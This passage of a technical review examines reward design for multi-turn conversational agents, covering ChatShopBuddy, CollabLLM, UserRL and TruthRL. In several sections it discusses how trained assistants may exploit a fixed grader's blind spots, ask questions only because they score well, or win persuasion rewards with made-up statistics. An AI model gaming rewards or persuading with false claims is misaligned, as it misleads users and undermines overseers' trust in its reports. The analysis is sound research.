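1. The model produces 16 rollouts for a query.
2. The team ranks them by reward and breaks ties in favor of shorter reasoning.
3. It divides the ranking into a top, middle and bottom third.
4. It keeps the first and last rollouts in the ranking, and fills about six more places at random from the three groups in proportion.
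5. It computes the advantages from the eight rollouts it kept.

All failed answers tie at 0, so if any rollout fails, the rollout ranked last is the failure with the longest reasoning. The rollout ranked first has the shortest reasoning among those with the highest reward. These two always enter the update, while each of the other fourteen has about a 43% chance. The model therefore trains more often on short successes and long failures, even though the advantage formula doesn't include length.

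Keeping both extremes also preserves any difference in reward among the 16 rollouts. If only one rollout failed, a random selection of eight would leave it out half the time and lose the contrast between success and failure.

The model's reasoning grew longer during training with ordinary GRPO and shorter with this selection, while the two versions performed about equally well on the task. The selection can therefore explain the shorter reasoning, but the improvement in correctness must come mostly from other parts of the training.

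### Results on 120 queries

The team ran each model four times on every test query. In the table, success means passing all three checks, and the quality score is an average over all answers, including incorrect ones.

| Model | Product correctness | Faithful descriptions | Success | pass^4 | Quality | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.3% | 31.7% | 12.7% | 0% | 0.628 | 2,803 |
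| After fine-tuning | 86.9% | 72.3% | 60.4% | 18.3% | 0.480 | 1,200 |
| After reinforcement learning | 93.4% | 85.0% | 75.2% | 34.2% | 0.633 | 633 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-reasoner | 86.1% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 19.2% | 0.620 | 1,412 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2% | 99.2% | 75.9% | 42.5% | 0.675 | not available |

Reinforcement learning raised the assistant's success rate by about 15 points and nearly halved the length of its reasoning. The number of queries it answered correctly all four times rose from 22 to 41, though much of this increase could result from the higher average success rate, a possibility that a later section examines. The assistant still failed at least once on the other 79 queries, about two thirds of the test.

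Training barely improved answer quality overall. Fine-tuning lowered it from the untrained model's 0.628 to 0.480, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.633. An answer of that quality earns a quality bonus of only about 0.05, so the reward provided little incentive to improve quality much further.

The table also shows that a good quality score is weak evidence of correctness. The untrained model scored nearly as high on quality as the finished assistant but got seven in eight answers wrong. A larger Qwen model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, had the highest quality score of all the models tested, 0.70, but a success rate of 8.3%. This may be partly because the quality criteria reward comparisons, explanations and warnings, which add claims that could be false.

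GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025, matched the trained assistant's success rate but misdescribed products in under 1% of its answers, compared with 15% for the assistant. Nearly all its failures must therefore involve product correctness, a check that covers the format and timing of product cards as well as the choice of products. A shopper would probably mind a false claim about a chair more than a missing card, but both reduce the reward to 0.

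The published success rates are also lower than the results of the separate checks imply. GPT-5.2's failure rates on the three checks add up to 12.9%, so at least 87% of its answers should have passed all three, yet the paper reports 75.9%. By the same calculation, the trained assistant should have reached at least 77.9%, but the paper reports 75.2%. Perhaps the product correctness column averages the four parts of that check, while success requires all four.

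### What the gate and the tool-use reward contributed

Cheng and colleagues also trained versions with part of the reward removed.

| Version | Success | pass^4 | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 75.2% | 34.2% | 0.633 |
| Without gating | 66.5% | 26.9% | 0.645 |
| Without the tool-use reward | 66.1% | 19.2% | 0.633 |
| Fine-tuning only | 60.4% | 18.3% | 0.480 |

Without gating, the assistant gave about 42 fewer correct answers out of 480 and its quality score was slightly higher, by 0.0125, as one would expect if polish can make up for errors. The quality gain is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of the full version's score between test runs (0.0096), so the loss of correctness is better evidence for the gate.

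The effect of the tool-use reward is harder to believe. It adds at most 0.05 to a reward that is already above 1, and only for answers with a quality of at least 0.7, which is higher than the assistant's average. Yet removing it lowered success by 9 points and erased nearly all the improvement in pass^4 over fine-tuning. A small bonus can still matter under GRPO, and better search parameters could well lead to better products. The assistant also made fewer rounds of tool calls with this reward. But the team reports only one result for each version, with no repeated training runs, and the airline agent's two sparse-reward runs finished 14 points apart, so the 9-point gap could partly reflect luck in training.

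The test is also small, with pass^4 based on 120 yes-or-no results. Verma puts the margin of error for a score near 50% on 100 questions at about ±10 points, and the 7-point gap between the gated and ungated versions is within that range.

The paper does not test the effect of rollout selection by itself. The row labeled as lacking rollout selection is the fine-tuned model, which had no reinforcement learning.

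### The same model taught and graded the assistant

DeepSeek-V3.2-reasoner wrote the examples for fine-tuning and then graded correctness, quality and tool use during reinforcement learning. The test uses the same two graders, and the paper names no other model for them. The assistant may therefore have learned what this grader accepts. If the grader regularly misses a certain kind of false claim, an answer containing one earns full credit in training and counts as a success in the test. The assistant's 13-point lead over DeepSeek-V3.2-reasoner has the same weakness, because only the assistant was trained on the grader's scores.

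The team compared the grader with human annotators who used the same criteria. Agreement on the correctness checks reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The correlation for quality was 0.71. These are good figures, but the team doesn't report whether the annotators saw answers from the assistant after reinforcement learning, when it had had the most opportunity to learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. One obvious weakness is that the strict quality criteria count a stock sentence announcing what the assistant will prioritize as strong evidence of a reasoned choice.

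*E-GenRM* (2026) trains a dedicated grader for shopping agents instead of relying on a general model. The grader's training includes rewards for correctly judging which of two answers is better and for checking factual claims against the evidence in the conversation. This could reduce the blind spots, but an agent trained against any fixed grader can still learn to exploit it.

Cheng and colleagues also wrote the benchmark themselves, and its training and test queries come from the same collection. They mention greater user satisfaction in their conclusion but report no test with shoppers. The checks compare product descriptions with the products, but it is unclear whether they verify general advice, such as how warm a sleeping bag needs to be.

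Real shoppers also tend to change their minds. *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a later project that shares an author with *ChatShopBuddy*, simulated shoppers who reveal and revise their requirements over as many as 30 assistant replies. GPT-5.5 graded the conversations. The success rate was 72% when the shopper wanted one clearly specified item but 48% when the assistant had to replan a bundle of products. In conversations that the shopper abandoned, the assistants scored 0.23 out of 2 for keeping track of what the shopper had told them, compared with 0.98 in the rest. *ChatShopBuddy*'s assistant had no practice at handling changed requirements, because each of its training conversations ended with its first answer.

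## Assistants rewarded for how a whole conversation goes

An assistant trained on single answers, as *ChatShopBuddy*'s was, can't earn more reward by asking the shopper a question. Many chat models have been trained under a similar limit, because the usual training on human preferences scores one reply at a time, and an answer that looks complete tends to score better than a question.

In an example from *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a language-processing library. The untrained assistant writes the code at once, but the code also converts the text to lowercase and deletes common words such as "the", which the user never asked for. The user objects, but the final program is still wrong. An assistant that first asks about the tokenizer and error handling produces code that passes every test.

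Two projects from 2025 tried to reward assistants for results beyond a single reply. CollabLLM, from Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech, scores a reply by simulating the conversation that would follow it. UserRL, from Salesforce and the University of Illinois, scores whole practice conversations and gives less weight to later progress.

### Scoring a reply by its simulated consequences

Let $t_{1:j}$ be the conversation up to and including the assistant's reply at turn $j$, let $t^f$ be the rest of the conversation, and let $g$ be the user's goal, which the assistant can't see. The multiturn-aware reward for the reply is the expected score of the whole conversation:

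$$\text{MR} = \mathbb{E}_{t^f}\big[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t^f \mid g)\big]$$

The conversation score $R^*$ adds up three parts:

$$R^* = S - \min(\lambda N, 1) + I$$

$S$ is task success, such as the correctness of the final answer. $N$ is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and $I$ is a model judge's score from 0 to 1 for qualities such as interactivity. For coding and mathematics, the team set $\lambda$ to 0.0005, so the length penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens and does not increase with further text.

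The expectation can't be computed exactly, so Wu and colleagues estimate it by averaging over three simulated continuations, each of up to two further turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. Scoring one reply can therefore take six more exchanges.

In the invented example below, reply A to the NLTK request is code that deletes common words, and reply B is a question about what to keep.

| Reply and continuation | Success | Tokens | Length penalty | Interactivity | Score |
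|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: user spots the error, assistant fixes it | 1 | 1,200 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A: user doesn't notice | 0 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| A: assistant fixes the wrong thing | 0 | 1,400 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| B: user answers, code works | 1 | 600 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| B: user answers, code works after a fix | 1 | 800 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| B: user answers vaguely, code fails | 0 | 800 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

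Reply A averages 0.03 and reply B averages 1.10. A reward for immediate task success would score them equally, since A is wrong and B contains no code. Of B's lead of 1.07, only 0.33 comes from leading to working code more often. The shorter text contributes 0.23 and the judge's interactivity score 0.50, so B would have scored well above A even if both replies had led to working code equally often.

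When Wu and colleagues scored the two real replies, a judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Both replies scored 0 on immediate task success, and adding length and interactivity to the score put the question slightly ahead. The multiturn-aware reward put the question far ahead once the simulation ran for two or three turns.

The multiturn-aware reward resembles the return-to-go from the first section, since both score a turn by what follows it. A return-to-go uses the one conversation that took place, while the multiturn-aware reward averages over several new continuations from the same point, so one confused user affects it less.

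### What CollabLLM gained

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with several algorithms, on about 500 simulated conversations for each of three tasks. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older algorithm related to GRPO that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of replies, making the higher-scoring one more probable relative to the other. In the online version of DPO, the model being trained takes part in the simulations. The prompted model in the table is Llama-3.1-8B without this training, instructed to ask clarifying questions. BLEU measures how closely a document's wording matches a reference text.

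| Model | Documents (BLEU) | Code (tests passed) | Math (accuracy) | Interactivity (documents / code / math) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 / 22 / 44 |
| Untrained, prompted | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 / 34 / 46 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 78 / 41 / 52 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 / 52 / 60 |

The paper's headline result is an 18.5% relative improvement in task performance for online DPO over the prompted model, averaged across the three tasks. In absolute terms, the gains are 1.8 BLEU points on documents, 2 percentage points on code and 4 on mathematics. Interactivity rose much more, by 46% on average, as one would expect because it is rewarded directly. Interactivity also didn't track the quality of the work very closely. On documents, online DPO had the highest interactivity score, but PPO's output was closer to the reference texts.

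The simulation itself seems to matter. On the document task, a reward with the same three parts but no simulated continuations did worse than the multiturn-aware versions, and performance generally improved as the simulation window grew from one turn to three. Wu and colleagues chose two turns to save computing.

In a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 201 participants each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three anonymous assistants: the untrained model, the prompted model or CollabLLM. Of those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. Average satisfaction was 17.6% higher. CollabLLM users also spent 10.4% less time than those with the untrained model and 15.6% less than those with the prompted model, which tended to ask unnecessary questions.

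This is better evidence than most projects in this area offer, though the participants rated their own documents and no outside readers did. The study also required everyone to complete at least eight exchanges, so it couldn't measure whether an assistant could finish the job in fewer. The time saved must therefore come from quicker exchanges or from fewer exchanges beyond the eighth.

Participants' comments were consistent with the numbers. One complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another said that CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given.

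### Learning which turns mattered

Running several simulations for every reply is expensive. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, replace the simulations with turn rewards learned from finished conversations. Alongside the assistant they train a second copy of the model, $\pi_\phi$, and compare it with a frozen original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The raw score of turn $k$ is

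$$\rho_k = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{k,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{k,t})}$$

where $y_{k,t}$ is the $t$-th token of that turn, $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and both probabilities depend on everything earlier in the conversation. The team trains the second copy so that the scores of all the turns, added together, predict how well the conversation turned out. A turn typical of good conversations ends up more probable under the second copy than under the original, which gives it a positive score. Nobody has to label individual turns.

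The raw scores drift in scale during training, so a normalized version uses them only to divide up the real outcome reward $R$:

$$r_k = R \cdot \frac{e^{\rho_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j/\eta}}$$

Suppose a conversation earns 0.8 and its three turns have raw scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With $\eta = 0.4$, the value the team used, the first turn gets 0.46 and the other two get 0.17 each. A very small $\eta$ would give nearly all the reward to the first turn, and a very large one would split it almost evenly.

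Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical advice, with simulated users who reveal what they need only gradually. The table gives accuracy for mathematics, BLEU for documents and a model judge's score out of 100 for medical advice.

| Training | Math | Documents | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| PPO, outcome reward | 26.8 | 40.6 | 58.4 |
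| PPO, learned turn rewards | 27.2 | 45.2 | 62.4 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| GRPO, outcome split at random | 26.6 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
| GRPO, outcome split by a model judge | 30.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 |
| GRPO, learned turn rewards | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |

The table does not include CollabLLM. Wang and colleagues describe it as PPO with simulated continuations, so the closest row is PPO with an outcome reward, which lacks both the continuations and the interactivity score. The learned rewards beat that version by 4.6 BLEU points on documents and 4 points on medical advice, but by almost nothing on mathematics. Whether they would beat the multiturn-aware reward itself remains untested.

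The paper's largest headline figure, a 34% improvement on mathematics, needs some unpacking. It comes from a close relative of GRPO and from a combined score that also deducts for length. Accuracy alone rose from 29.1% to 32.5%, and the rest of the improvement is shorter output. (The published scores imply a deduction of about 5 points per 1,000 tokens, ten times what the text states.)

The learned split beat the random split, a useful control, by 4 to 10 points under GRPO. In the retail experiment, by contrast, crediting turns by progress worked no better than crediting random ones. The learned split also gave every turn some share of the reward, while the retail agent's progress credit usually went to a single turn. The learned scores partly match human judgment, too. Three experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, and the normalized scores matched 48 of their 64 choices.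 Random picks would match about 16, and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58.

### UserRL: counting late progress for less

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight environments in which an agent has to achieve a goal through conversation. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on five of them: booking travel to suit a user's unstated preferences, solving story riddles, working out a hidden number rule, τ-bench customer service, and persuading a user to change their mind. They used the other three only for testing: clarifying a vague request, guessing what the user is thinking of, and answering questions by web search. Qwen3-32B simulated the users in training, and GPT-4o simulated them in testing. Conversations could last up to 16 turns.

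Most environments give rewards along the way. In the travel environment, for instance, asking about a relevant preference earns 0.2, a successful search earns 0.2, and choosing the best option earns 1.0. The team then had two decisions to make, and their paper is useful mainly because it varies them separately.

One decision is how to turn the rewards $r_t$ into a score for the whole conversation, which GRPO needs in order to compare rollouts:

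$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is a plain sum. The team's discounted version uses $\gamma = 0.8$, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.64 at turn 3 and 0.21 at turn 8.

The other decision is how much credit to give each turn. Qian and colleagues tried equal credit for all turns, a return-to-go for each turn, and the turn's own reward rescaled to a range of 0.5 to 1. The table gives average scores over all eight environments.

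| Conversation score | Credit for each turn | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Equal | 0.466 | 0.508 |
| Discounted | Equal | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Discounted | Return-to-go | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Discounted | Rescaled turn reward | 0.515 | 0.534 |

Discounting raised the average for both models. Neither finer method of assigning credit improved on equal credit, which also did best in the retail experiment.

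The average counts every test task equally, so it depends heavily on travel bookings, which make up 471 of the 1,010 tasks and account for more than half of the 8B model's gain. On the 165 customer service tasks, discounting lowered the 8B model's successes from 35 to 30 but raised the 4B model's from 22 to 33. This difference looks more like noise than an effect of the discount, but the paper reports no repeated training runs that would test this.

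Discounting did lead the agent to start earning rewards sooner. The 8B model's score on a measure that gives more weight to early rewards rose from 0.453 to 0.652. Its last rewarded turn, however, came slightly later on average, at 6.6 instead of 6.2.

This seems to conflict with the results of Ma and colleagues, whose app-using agents learned to skip necessary steps under a much milder discount of 0.95. Most of UserRL's environments reward partial progress, so an agent can often get some of the reward sooner without skipping any steps.

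### Why unshaped turn rewards led to collapse

Qian and colleagues also mention a version that credited each turn with only the reward it earned itself. Training collapsed quickly, and they left this version out of the comparison. They say this happened because most turns earn nothing, so a clarifying question that makes a later success possible gets no credit.

The problem is worse under the paper's own formula, which can discourage asking questions even when the questions worked. To get a turn's advantage, the formula subtracts the group's average score for whole conversations from the turn's credit, then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two of four rollouts succeed and earn 1 on the last turn, and the other two earn 0. If a conversation's score is the plain sum of its turn rewards, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The final answer in a successful rollout gets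 an advantage of +1, but each question before it gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1, the same as every turn in the failed rollouts.

The finer credit schemes avoid the collapse but have milder versions of the same fault. The rescaled reward gives 0.5 to every turn that earned nothing, so within a group, an insightful question in a good conversation can get the same credit as a pointless one in a bad conversation. The return-to-go gives more credit to turns close to a reward, even though the decisive question may have come at the start. Qian and colleagues acknowledge both problems, so it is safest to apply their conclusion that conversation scoring matters more than turn credit only to these formulas. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that turn credit learned from outcomes did help.

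### Fine-tuning first

All the UserRL models in the table began with supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides. Models trained without this step leveled off early at lower scores, and in some environments the fine-tuned models ended up scoring more than twice as high. As with *ChatShopBuddy*, the likely reason is that GRPO can't reinforce useful questions if a model never asks any.

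The 4B model's average rose from 0.293 before training to 0.527 after. We can't tell how much of that gain came from imitating GPT-4o, because the results table has no model trained with fine-tuning alone.

Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) describes training the small model Qwen3.5-2B to collaborate better. Supervised fine-tuning on about 5,000 multi-turn examples cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 62.9% to 40.3%. With reinforcement learning, accuracy was 67.4%, but the model's score on the paper's measure of collaboration improved less than with supervised fine-tuning.

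### Five students and two guessing games

Qian and colleagues also had people play the user in two environments, the story riddles and the game of guessing what the user is thinking of. Five doctoral students in computer science split the tasks. In the guessing game, the 4B model found the answer in 78% of tasks with the students and 61% with GPT-4o, while the 8B model found it in 78% and 56%. On the riddles, the 4B model scored 0.30 with the students and 0.18 with GPT-4o.

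The simulator, GPT-4o, mostly answered yes, no or maybe, while the students sometimes added hints, such as roughly how long ago an event had happened, although they had been told to judge the guesses without giving the answer away. Qian and colleagues see this as a sign that people treat an agent as a collaborator. It at least suggests that the agents can use hints. But the hints made the game easier, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents work better with people. The guessing game has only 41 tasks, and the students were friendly computer scientists, who are not much like customers dealing with a delayed flight.

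### How many questions are enough

CollabLLM encourages clarifying questions, while UserRL discourages them. In UserRL, if a question earns nothing itself and delays success by one turn, the final reward shrinks by a fifth. The question is then worth asking only if it multiplies the chance of success by at least 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, for example by raising it from 60% to 75%. An agent that already has an 85% chance should never ask, because even raising it to 100% wouldn't make up for the delay. That seems fine for a guessing game, where a mistake does little harm, but much too hasty for a cancellation that the agent can't undo.

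In CollabLLM, a 100-token exchange about the user's preferences adds a length penalty of 0.05, which a higher interactivity score can easily outweigh. This should make the assistant ask too much, and there is some evidence that it does. Wu and colleagues tested the coding-trained version on Abg-CoQA, a set of clear and ambiguous questions about short stories. An assistant should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and otherwise answer directly.

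| Model | Right choice on ambiguous questions | Right choice on clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |

CollabLLM asked for clarification on far more of the ambiguous questions, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Wu and colleagues stress the average of the two columns, on which CollabLLM comes first. That average gives ambiguous and clear questions equal weight, as if each made up half of all questions. If asking a needless question is as bad as failing to ask a needed one, the trained model beats the untrained one only when more than about a third of users' questions are ambiguous. The share may well be that high when people are drafting an essay, but it's unlikely to be when they're asking a shop about its opening hours.

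The simulated user also affects whether the agent learns to ask questions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) compares seven models in the user's role. In successful conversations, simulated users who volunteered too much information led the agent to ask 0.26 fewer questions and make about one fewer tool call, for exactly the same reward. An agent that trains with such users has little reason to learn to ask. Making the simulated users more reticent doesn't easily solve this, since *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) found that agents trained that way didn't serve reticent users any better.

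### What an agent may learn from a reward for interactivity or persuasion

CollabLLM's score has no gate of the kind that *ChatShopBuddy* used. In coding tasks, task success and interactivity are each worth up to 1 and are added together, so an engaging conversation that ends in broken code can score as much as a dull one that ends in working code. Under the published instructions for judging interactivity, an assistant gets the top mark if it is very engaging and asks all the relevant questions, regardless of correctness. This is a reasonable way to measure the two things separately, but as a reward it can train an assistant to ask questions because they score well, whether or not it needs the answers. Wang and colleagues left interactivity out and rewarded only the result minus a small penalty for length. In a tutoring example they show, the assistant's first reply, which dealt with an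 ambiguity in the request, still received a higher learned turn score than its later replies.

UserRL's persuasion environment has a more serious problem, because the reward does not depend on whether the agent's arguments are true. The simulated user starts out strongly agreeing with a contested claim, on a subject such as technology policy, and the agent always has to argue against it. The agent earns a sixth of a point for each step the user moves towards strong disagreement on a seven-level scale, so a made-up statistic that moves the user two steps earns as much as a real one with the same effect.

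The reward also has the same flaw as the cyclist's reward in the first section. The agent gains when the user moves towards disagreement but loses nothing when the user moves back, so it gets more reward from a user who wavers than from one who is convinced once and stays convinced. Penalizing backward steps would make the reward a difference in progress, as in potential-based shaping, and remove this incentive. Qian and colleagues don't report any agent exploiting the flaw.

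Training made the 4B model more persuasive by the paper's measure, raising its score from 0.40 to between 0.45 and 0.58, depending on the version. The trained 8B models scored 0.50 to 0.54, close to the untrained 14B model and GPT-4o-mini (both 0.53), but the paper gives no score for an untrained 8B model. Persuasion was one of five environments used to train a single set of weights, which also handles customer service and travel bookings. The paper doesn't test whether training made the agent more likely to talk customers into things, so a team worried about that would want to test for it.

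### Later results with newer models

CollabLLM's results come from Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model that passed 9% of the code tests and solved 11% of the mathematics problems before training. Even the best trained version failed at least five problems in six, so a lack of clarifying questions can't have been its main difficulty. A current assistant fails for other reasons and may already ask better questions. The argument for judging a reply by its consequences doesn't depend on the model, but the size of the benefit surely does. UserRL has a milder form of the same limitation. Its 8B model had a higher average score than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.470) and GPT-4o (0.445), but both have long since been replaced.

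*CollabSciReM* (Gaddipati, Rabby and Auer, 2026) applied CollabLLM's reward to conversations about scientific research, with mixed results. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the reward cut Llama-3.1-8B's answers from 1,644 tokens to 479 and raised accuracy from 22.6% to 30.0%. Qwen2.5-7B's answers also got much shorter, but its accuracy slipped from 29.5% to 29.0%. Adding scores for sound justification, logic and novelty brought accuracy to 31.7% for Llama and 33.5% for Qwen. These are old models too, but the result suggests that the general reward reliably shortens answers, and that whether it improves them depends on the model and the task.

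The most informative follow-up is *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B on similar tasks. The GRPO reward for the whole conversation was the task score minus a very small penalty for the user's effort. On writing tasks, the assistant handed over its first draft and stopped, even though this reward should have encouraged it to ask questions. The untrained model had done the same, so the rollouts contained hardly any uses of feedback for GRPO to reinforce.

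Zeng and colleagues got around this with a prompt that makes the assistant choose, at each turn, whether to ask a question, write a draft or submit. Before showing a draft, the assistant also predicts the user's response and revises the draft if that prediction is a complaint. The full method, called CToM, trains the assistant to make these predictions, using a supervised loss on the simulated user's actual replies.

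| Version | Math | Code | Writing | Assistant turns per writing task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 | 1.0 |
| GRPO, plain prompt | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| GRPO, new prompt, task score only | 77.2 | 48.1 | 18.1 | 5.8 |
| CToM | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 | 4.9 |
| CToM without the effort penalty | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

The third row shows that the new prompt alone made the assistant interact, without a reward for interactivity. But the extra conversation did little to improve results on code or writing until the assistant also learned to predict the user. The differences on code are small compared with the standard error of about 3 points, while those on mathematics are more reliable.

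The last row shows that removing the effort penalty, which encourages efficiency, raised all three scores, though only slightly on writing, where every conversation then ran to the six-turn limit. The penalty's weight was just 0.01, but it still determines the update when the task scores in a group are equal.

CToM almost stopped asking questions on mathematics and code, where the request already contains most of what the assistant needs, but questions still made up about a third of its actions on writing. When Zeng and colleagues added a bonus to keep all three actions in use, the assistant asked more questions and got lower task scores in every domain. They have so far tested CToM only with simulated users.

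## Question answering: a separate reward for declining to answer

Sometimes neither the user nor the model has the missing information. A customer may ask for a partner airline's baggage fee when nothing the model has learned or retrieved includes it. A reliable agent says it doesn't know. A sparse outcome reward gives that reply the same 0 as a wrong fee, so training favours inventing a fee, which could be right.

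### When guessing pays

Under a sparse reward, declining earns 0 and guessing earns $p$ on average, where $p$ is the chance that the model's best answer is right, so guessing has a higher expected reward than declining even at $p = 0.01$. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that nine of the ten widely used language model tests they examined grade this way.

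Now let a wrong answer cost $c$ points. Answering beats declining when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$ the threshold is 50%, and with $c = 3$ it is 75%. A model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 on average by answering in the first case and loses 0.6 in the second. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the threshold into the instructions of each test, so that everyone knows when a guess is worthwhile. (They give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their own formula gives 3.)

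### TruthRL's three-valued reward

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this rule with $c = 1$, so a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. The table shows the advantages GRPO computes from these scores in three invented groups of four rollouts, with the sparse reward's advantages in brackets.

| Group | Right answer | Declined | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
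| 2 right, 1 declined, 1 wrong | 0.90 (1.00) | −0.30 (−1.00) | −1.51 (−1.00) |
| 1 right, 1 declined, 2 wrong | 1.51 (1.73) | 0.30 (−0.58) | −0.90 (−0.58) |
| 1 declined, 3 wrong | | 1.73 (0) | −0.58 (0) |

Declining gets a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is the 50% threshold applied to one group. According to the paper, any group with a right answer discourages declining, but the second row is an exception. In the third row, the sparse reward produces no update.

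The team trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with up to 50 web pages each, and tested them on CRAG and three question sets based on Wikipedia. A larger model compared each answer with a reference answer. The next table gives the results for Llama with retrieved documents.

| Training | CRAG: right | CRAG: wrong | CRAG: declined | Four tests: right | Four tests: wrong | Four tests: declined |
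|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Supervised, with "I don't know" examples | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Every model's prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, but by the end of training with the two-valued reward, the model almost never did. Across the four tests, TruthRL's share of right answers was 7.8 points lower than the two-valued version's, and its share of wrong answers was 28.9 points lower. TruthRL is therefore the better model for anyone who considers a wrong answer more than about a quarter as bad as a right answer is good.

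Wei and colleagues also say that TruthRL increases accuracy, which is true of Llama with documents when compared with the untrained model. Llama's average accuracy without documents fell from 32.1% to 31.0%, and Qwen's accuracy fell both with and without documents.

The improvement doesn't seem to depend on one particular judge. On CRAG, the truthfulness score, which is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 37.2 with the usual judge and 35.6 and 39.7 with two others.

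### Richer rewards that didn't help

The team tried two additions. For the first, they sampled 256 answers to each training question before training. If none was right, they marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge and gave the model a reward of 1 for declining it. This raised the two-valued version's average truthfulness score from 4.5 to 11.7 but lowered the three-valued version's from 25.6 to 23.2. The team attributes the drop to the marks going out of date as the model learns.

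The second addition was a judge's score for reasoning quality. They tried multiplying the reward by this score, adding the score to the reward, and applying it only to correct answers. All three versions scored slightly below plain TruthRL on CRAG, at 35.6 to 37.0.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, argue that a fixed threshold of 50% doesn't account for how hard each question is. They add $1 - 2\hat{p}$ to the advantage for declining, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. But this term changes sign at 50%, as TruthRL's own advantage does, so it strengthens the existing incentive without moving the threshold. The method beat TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 test sets, about what would be expected by chance. The team trained each version once, and the version with the term at 0.3 of its strength did much worse than the versions without it or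 with it at full strength, so the results are probably noisy.

The grader's quality mattered far more than any of these refinements. When Wei and colleagues replaced the model judge with a simple rule-based check, the agent declined 96% of questions and got none right. A strict check probably marks many correct answers wrong because of their wording, which makes declining the best policy for nearly every question.

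### Choosing the penalty

Wei and colleagues varied the reward for declining while keeping 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If declining earns $a$, answering has the higher expected reward only when the probability of being right is above a threshold of $(1+a)/2$. The last two columns give the resulting models' scores under different penalties for a wrong answer, in points per 100 questions.

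| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at $c = 1$ | Score at $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

The team concludes that a reward of 0 for declining gives the best balance. But their truthfulness score sets $c$ to 1, as the training reward does. If a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one gains, the most cautious model scores best, and the standard TruthRL model scores slightly worse than one that declines every question.

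The right $c$ therefore depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. A wrong film date does little harm, but a wrong baggage rule can cost a family a large fee at the gate. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms in general-purpose tests, because the harms vary with the problem, the application and the users. An airline can do this more easily because it knows its application and can estimate the harm its mistakes cause.

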